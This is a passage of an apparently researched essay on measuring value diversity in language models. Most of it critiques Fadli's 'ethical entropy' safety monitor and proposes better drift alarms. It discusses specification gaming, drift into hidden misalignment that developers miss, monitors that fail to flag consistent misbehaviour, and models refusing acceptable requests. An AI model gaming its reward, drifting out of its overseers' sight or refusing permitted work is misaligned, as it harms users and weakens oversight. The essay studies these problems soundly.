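This rules out pure noise for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it doesn't show that the rankings measure thousands of separate values. Grok and Claude gave the answers that most often differed from the other models', and Tim found that their rankings were negatively correlated. A single tendency to comply or be cautious could produce much of this pattern, with "copyright respect" winning whenever a model declines a request. Comparing the full ranking with one predicted only from how cautious a model is would help test this.

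Tim also tested the rankings in longer conversations. He used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI system questions another and a grader scores the transcript. Across 20 pairs of values and four models, the rankings did better than chance at predicting which value a model would favour. They predicted differences between models for only some pairs of models. This was an easy test because it used the four models with the most predictable answers and pairs of values with large predicted differences.

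In a harder test, Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, expecting fewer refusals, but the overall refusal rate did not fall. Only Grok 4 refused less often, and only on questions that Claude had generated (p = 0.02). With four models and two sets of questions, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 15% of the time. Tim suggests that training may instil something like fixed rules about refusals, which override other priorities. He describes the project as an interim note. The rankings also rely on the assumption that a model's preferences don't depend on context, which the distractor experiments give reason to doubt.

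### A test procedure

The following tests fit the sampling plan described earlier, which already includes clear-cut questions and several wordings.

1. Score the clear-cut controls. If the version with the falsified accounts has nearly as much entropy as the original, the model or the classifier is unstable. Reading 20 of the control responses should show which. Someone should also check that the answers are right, because a consistent answer can be wrong. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, DeepSeek-V3's consistency on the emoji task exceeded its accuracy by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.
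2. Paraphrase the question, then clarify it. Paraphrases test sensitivity to wording. A clarified version adds the missing facts, for example that the colleague takes about a pound a week, and tests for ambiguity.
3. Ask people the same questions. Thirty people per question give a standard error of about 9 percentage points when they are evenly divided.
4. Label reasons and verdicts separately. Reports justified by honesty and private talks justified by compassion form a coherent pattern. If the reasons are the same whatever the verdict, the model may be choosing almost at random between close options. Reasons can also reveal indecision that a verdict hides. In Lee and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B reasoned that an action might be "a necessary evil" and then answered with a flat "no".
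5. Predict answers to new questions. Estimate the model's priorities from 15 of the contested questions and use them to predict the other five. Include a simpler prediction based only on how cautious the model is.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures whether a model is more uncertain on the items where people disagree more. It correlates the variance of people's answers with the variance of the model's answers across items, where the variance is p(1 − p) if a share p of the answers is yes. Suppose 50%, 80% and 95% of people would report the colleague in three versions of the case, and a model recommends reporting 50%, 20% and 5% of the time. The variances are identical and the correlation is 1, but the model opposes the majority in two of the three cases. The study therefore also measures the distance between the distributions of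 people's answers and the model's. With only 20 questions, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77.

People may disagree because they imagine different facts or because they rank values differently. A model's answers could vary for either reason, even if the correlation is strong. The clarified question helps distinguish between the two.

| Result | Most likely cause |
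|---|---|
| Controls score nearly as high as contested questions, and the responses really do differ | unstable answers |
| Controls score high, but the responses all give the same advice | labelling errors |
| Answers differ between paraphrases but hardly vary within each one | sensitivity to wording |
| The score drops once the prompt supplies the missing facts | ambiguous wording |
| People disagree, but the model always gives the same answer | a fixed preference, or one reading of an ambiguous question |
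| Verdicts vary, but the stated reasons don't | near-random choice between close options |
| Priorities predict new answers no better than a measure of caution does | a general tendency to comply or refuse |
| Variety remains after clarification and paraphrasing, reasons fit the verdicts, and the priorities predict new answers | diverse values |

A score can have several causes, so the size of each change matters more than whether there was any change. If clarifying the coffee-fund prompt lowers the answers' effective number from 2.5 to 2.2, missing facts explain only a small part of the variety, but if the number falls to 1.1, they explain nearly all of it.

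## Checking a published measure: the "ethical entropy" of model goals

*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) is one of the few studies that turn the entropy of model behaviour into a complete safety measure. It sorts responses into five categories, computes the Shannon entropy of the labels, calls the result "ethical entropy", and proposes limits on it that regulators could enforce. It describes each stage, from labelling to alarm, in enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic.

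### Why the entropy is supposed to rise

The idea comes from an earlier theory. Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, gives an AI system a probability for each goal it might pursue and defines ethical entropy, S, as the Shannon entropy of these probabilities. By analogy with thermodynamics, S grows unless someone works against it:

dS/dt = σ − γ

Here σ is the rate at which entropy builds up, and γ is the rate at which "alignment work", such as training on human feedback, removes it. The two main sources of σ, according to Fadli, are random noise in training and specification gaming, in which a system exploits loopholes in its reward. Fadli argues that far more settings of a model's parameters are misaligned than aligned, so a model whose parameters change at random will end up misaligned.

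Even if that were true, entropy would be a strange way to detect it, because it measures how spread out the goals are, not whether they are good. Fadli acknowledges that zero entropy means perfect alignment only "if that goal is the intended one". This condition matters because a system that finds a loophole and exploits it every time also has zero entropy, although the theory treats such specification gaming as a source of entropy.

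The theory's evidence is a simulation that integrates the equation above. Without alignment work, S rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 nats, and with plenty of it, S fell to zero. But without alignment work the program adds σ at every step and subtracts nothing, so S would grow however real models behave. The reported significance test also looks wrong, because the published averages and standard deviations give a t-statistic of about 7, not 14.2.

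Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, examine the same analogy more carefully. They point out that drift would have to lead to misalignment that developers don't notice, since developers would correct the obvious kind. But hidden misalignment is also a very specific state, so it isn't clear why a model should drift towards it and not away from it. The argument works only if hidden misalignment takes up much more of the space of possible models than alignment does, there is a path between the two that doesn't harm performance, and training tends to end up in the larger region. They don't know of anyone who has tested these claims.

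In their own small experiment, they trained two models on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor penalised alignment. Llama 3 70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so. They conclude that the drift hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, though it might hold for more powerful ones.

### From responses to a score

Fadli's measurement has four steps.

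1. Define the categories. "Helpful and aligned" is accurate, safe help that fits the user's intent. "Helpful and misaligned" is an attempt to help that goes against the user's values or constraints. An aligned refusal turns down a harmful request, and a misaligned refusal turns down an acceptable one. The fifth category is for off-topic or meaningless responses.
2. Train a classifier. Three annotators labelled 1,500 responses, 300 per category, and a fourth settled disagreements. Fadli used these to train T5-base, a small language model from Google. It reached 94.2% accuracy on validation data.
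3. Sample. Each model answered 100 prompts, 100 times each, at temperature 0.7. Half of the prompts came from TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions, and half from AdvBench, which has harmful requests.
4. Score. The classifier labelled every response, and the entropy of the labels for each prompt gave S.

Ethical entropy averaged 0.70 nats for models described as "base" and 0.12 nats for tuned ones, equivalent to 2.0 and 1.1 effective categories. With 10,000 responses per model, sampling error can't explain a gap this large.

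The gap's meaning depends on which models Fadli compared. According to the methods section, true base versions of Claude and Gemini were not available, so Fadli used older chat models instead.

| Family | "Base" model | Tuned model | Reported drift of the "base" model, nats per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | public base version | public instruction-tuned version | 0.013 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-base | gpt-4-turbo | 0.013 |
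| Claude | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.012 |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.013 |

Claude 3 Opus had extensive alignment training and the base version of Llama 3 had none, yet their drift rates were nearly identical. That is hard to explain if alignment work holds entropy down.

We would also expect entropy to fall somewhat without any ethical improvement, because Khoriaty and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo's answers less diverse even on everyday requests.

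### Five categories and no values

None of the five categories names a value. The four coffee-fund responses from the start are each based on a different value, but all four would probably count as "helpful and aligned". Their ethical entropy would then be zero, although their effective number of values is 4.

The categories instead combine what a response does (helps, refuses or goes off topic) with a judgment about whether it should have. Entropy treats all five labels alike, so a switch between two good responses counts the same as a switch between a good one and a bad one. These invented models show the consequences.

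| Model | Ethical entropy | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|
| Always helpful and aligned | 0 | 0% |
| Always helpful but misaligned | 0 | 100% |
| Misaligned in 10% of responses to each prompt, otherwise helpful and aligned | 0.33 | 10% |
| Misaligned in 90% of responses to each prompt, otherwise helpful and aligned | 0.33 | 90% |
| Rightly helps on half the prompts and rightly refuses the other half | 0 per prompt, 0.69 if pooled | 0% |

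Fadli computes entropy separately for each prompt, so the model in the last row gets an appropriate score. Pooling the labels first would have given a model a worse score for refusing exactly the AdvBench requests it should refuse.

The proposed regulatory maximum is 0.2 nats. A model that gave misaligned responses 95% of the time on every prompt, and helpful, aligned ones otherwise, would pass with an entropy of 0.199 nats, while one that gave misaligned responses only 10% of the time would fail.

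Models also fail consistently in practice. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models 100-turn tasks such as keeping track of a warehouse's stock. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns when the models could see the whole conversation, including their own earlier mistakes. Repeated answers became more similar in the one model, out of three, for which similarity was measured, so a monitor that measured only variety would have missed the failure.

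### How much of the score is labelling error

The classifier's task is harder than its accuracy suggests, because the same words can belong in different categories depending on the request. "I can't help with that" is an aligned response to a request for a bomb recipe but a misaligned response to a request for a bread recipe. In the published pseudocode, the classifier receives the response but not the prompt. If the real program works the same way, the classifier has to infer the request from the refusal.

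The description of the training data probably also omits a selection step. Six responses to each of 250 prompts give exactly the 1,500 responses in the data, even though a filter removed poor responses. Natural responses would also rarely fall into five groups of exactly 300.

According to Fadli's error analysis, the classifier labelled 2.1% of "helpful and aligned" responses as "helpful and misaligned". Suppose a model is always helpful and aligned, and this error strikes every prompt equally often. The measured entropy is then

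−(0.979 ln 0.979 + 0.021 ln 0.021) = 0.10 nats

That is most of the 0.12 reported for tuned models. If the errors cluster on a few prompts, which is likely when a model writes nearly the same thing 100 times, the average is lower.

The confusion rates also allow a correction like the one derived for value labels. With only two labels, an entropy of 0.12 means that 2.6% of responses carry the rarer one. Correcting for errors in both directions reduces that share to about 0.5% and the entropy to 0.03. Labelling errors therefore don't account for the gap between the two groups of models, but they make the tuned models' figure close to meaningless, because the true entropy could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.12.

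Fadli checks for this and reports that adding 10% random noise to the labels changed the entropy by less than 0.02 nats. That can't be right if the noise is uniform, with each affected response getting one of the five labels at random. A split of 97.4% to 2.6% would become 89.7%, 4.3% and three shares of 2%, which raises the entropy from 0.12 to 0.47 nats.

The objection doesn't depend on that particular split. Uniform noise mixes the original shares with an even distribution, and the entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts. The rise is therefore at least

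0.1 × (ln 5 − S)

which is 0.15 nats for a score of 0.12 and 0.09 for a score of 0.70. A rise below 0.02 would require a starting score above 1.4. Perhaps the noise only shuffled labels among the responses to a prompt. That would leave the shares unchanged, but then the test would say nothing about classifier errors.

Fadli also argues that the remaining confusions matter little because they involve categories with similar implications for safety. But the entropy formula doesn't account for similarity between categories. The classifier labelled 8.3% of misaligned refusals as aligned ones, so a model that wrongly refused everything could have a measured entropy of 0.29 nats instead of 0.

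The comparison with human labels is better evidence. On 200 responses, the classifier's entropy scores had a correlation of 0.91 with scores computed from the annotators' labels. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so a classifier that overstated every score by 0.10 nats could still do this well. It is also unclear how the 200 responses were grouped. If each response was its own group, the human score measured disagreement among the three annotators, not variation in the model's behaviour.

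### Thirteen nats in a thousand steps

The paper's central claim is that entropy rises over time in models with little alignment. Fadli reports a drift of 0.013 nats per step in the "base" models over 1,000 simulated interactions. At a constant rate, entropy would rise by 13 nats. But the maximum entropy for five categories is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, which a model starting from zero would reach after 124 steps.

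The final score of 0.70 doesn't fit the headline rate either. A steady rise from zero to 0.70 over 1,000 steps would be 0.0007 nats per step. In the paper's case study of a conversational system, the score rose by 0.36 nats in 500 interactions, which is also about 0.0007 each. The headline rate is about 18 times higher. According to the methods section, the simulation assumed a constant rate, so a short initial rise that soon levelled off would not explain the difference.

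That assumption is the larger problem. The theory is about parameters that change during training, but a model's parameters don't change while it answers prompts. The methods section describes no change to the models between steps that could make them drift. Fadli supplied the steady rise as an input to the simulation rather than observing it.

"Effective alignment work" has the same problem, because Fadli calculates it as γ = σ − dS/dt. The tuned models' entropy hardly changed, so γ nearly equals σ, the "base" model's drift rate. The paper's condition for robust control requires γ to exceed σ by at least 0.001. By the definition of γ, this means entropy must keep falling by at least 0.001 nats per step, which no model can do for long. None of the four tuned models meets the condition.

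In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured drift in models that were actually changing. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. GPT-4o labelled each response as supportive, neutral or opposed. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral responses on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on a synthetic instruction dataset, its share of supportive responses rose instead, by 15 points.

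These results show the direction of each change, which an entropy score would not. If a model goes from 60% neutral and 40% supportive to 40% neutral and 60% supportive, its entropy stays at 0.67 nats. Bhatia and colleagues don't treat drift as misalignment. A move towards neutral answers may be an improvement or a loss, depending on the question and who is judging.

Deployed models can also change when a provider replaces them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model APIs over more than four months, which suggested that undisclosed changes were common. This is a good reason to monitor models after release, even if Fadli's theory is wrong about why they change.

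### An alarm that would hardly ever stop

Fadli's monitoring program draws 50 responses to each new prompt and computes S. If S differs from the previous prompt's score by more than 0.001 nats, the program raises an alarm and triggers retraining.

The smallest possible change from a score of zero is much larger than that. If all 50 responses to one prompt get the same label, and all but one do for the next prompt, S rises from 0 to 0.098.

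The usual sampling error can be worked out from a formula that Yu and Miao (2026), in *Berry-Esseen bounds for estimators of entropy and diversity indices on countable alphabets*, use for the plug-in estimate. For n responses, the variance is approximately

Var(ln p) / n

where p is the share of the label that a random response receives. For the 97.4/2.6 split, Var(ln p) is 0.33, so the standard error with 50 responses is √(0.33/50) = 0.08 nats. The threshold is about one eightieth of that. If every prompt had this same split and nothing about the model ever changed, two consecutive scores would differ by more than the threshold 73% of the time. Real prompts differ from one another, which would set off still more alarms. Bringing the standard error down to 0.001 would take about 330,000 responses per prompt.

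Fadli suggests saving money by drawing 20 to 50 responses in low-risk interactions and more when drift seems likely. Varying the sample size would cause additional false alarms. By the approximation that Arora and colleagues prove, the plug-in estimate for five labels is too low by about 0.10 nats with 20 responses and 0.04 with 50. Going from 20 to 50 responses would therefore raise the score by about 60 times the threshold, even without drift.

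Even without noise in the scores, the alarm would miss the paper's own example of drift, because the conversational system's entropy rose by 0.0007 nats per interaction, which is under the limit of 0.001. The stricter limit of 0.0005 that Fadli suggests for safety-critical systems would catch it. The program also takes a threshold of 0.2 nats and a window of 100 interactions as inputs but never uses them. Comparing averages over a window would have worked considerably better.

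### What the method can support

Fadli states several limitations. The five categories might not capture strategic deception, the classifier is limited by the quality of its training data, the experiments took place in simulated environments, and collecting 10,000 responses per model is expensive. The theory paper also describes its simulation as a simplified abstraction and calls for measurements on real models.

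The paper also tests some of its choices. Annotators' agreement was 0.87 with five categories and 0.72 with seven, which is a fair reason to use five. Average scores were stable for temperatures from 0.5 to 0.9 and for 50 to 200 responses per prompt, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.12 probably doesn't depend on a particular temperature or number of responses. Because these checks concern the size of the average score, they can't show that the score measures alignment or that it rises over time.

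The score still measures how consistently a model behaves when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, which can be useful. If a model complies with a harmful request three times out of 100, a user who can retry 100 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. High entropy on an AdvBench prompt could help someone find such a case and read the responses. Comparing Llama's true base model with its tuned version is also a legitimate use of the score, provided that nobody treats the difference as a measure of how ethical the models are.

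### Redesigning the measure

A better version would use separate labels for conduct, for the verdict on that conduct, and for the values that the response expresses. The classifier would see the prompt as well as the response. Off-topic responses would have their own share and stay out of the entropy. Among the rest, if m is the misaligned share, the original score splits into parts:

S = H(m) + (1 − m) × H(aligned) + m × H(misaligned)

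H(m) is the entropy of the verdicts, and the other two terms are the entropy of conduct (helping or refusing) among the aligned and the misaligned responses. Suppose a model responds to a borderline request 100 times. It helps acceptably 45 times, refuses acceptably 45 times, and does each unacceptably 5 times. S is then 1.02 nats, of which only 0.33 comes from the verdicts and 0.69 comes from switching between helping and refusing.

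The report for each model should give m itself, because H(m) is the same whether m is 10% or 90%. As a precedent, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance), and stress that bias exists only relative to a target. For open-ended safety questions, where they had no such target, they reported only the variance.

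Their main measure is the share of total error that comes from variance. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this ratio counts a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same output, and that the ratio can be high even when the errors are tiny. Reporting the misaligned share and the entropy separately avoids both problems.

A separate entropy for values would then show changes that ethical entropy does not capture. If an update reduced the effective number of values in a model's coffee-fund advice from 2.5 to 1.2, while every response remained acceptable, ethical entropy would be zero both before and after the update.

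An alarm needs to use the same prompts at every check, so that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for changes in the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends estimating a score's normal behaviour and then looking for persistent departures from it. The thresholds below assume that every prompt has the 97.4/2.6 split and that each check draws 50 new responses per prompt.

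| Comparison between two checks | Standard error of the difference | Threshold at three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on one prompt | 0.12 nats | 0.35 nats |
| Average entropy on the same 100 prompts | 0.012 nats | 0.035 nats |
| Misaligned share on the same 100 prompts | 0.3 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

The lowest of these entropy thresholds is 35 times Fadli's, but it is still low enough to detect a change far smaller than the gap between the "base" and tuned models. About 0.3% of comparisons would exceed a threshold of three standard errors by chance alone, so weekly checks could produce a false alarm in up to one year in seven.

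Repeated checks with a looser rule raise many more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) ran a common test with a 5% error rate every time new data arrived, and the test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative accumulates evidence so that the total chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often someone checks.

Li's method also separates changes in the model from changes in the classifier, which matters here because Fadli recommends retraining the classifier continually. The researcher keeps a fixed set of human-labelled responses and regularly runs the current classifier on it. Any change in their scores must come from the classifier. In Li's experiments, this correctly identified an unannounced new version of the scoring model in all 60 runs. Fadli's 200 hand-labelled test responses could serve as the fixed set, as long as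 they stay out of the classifier's training data.
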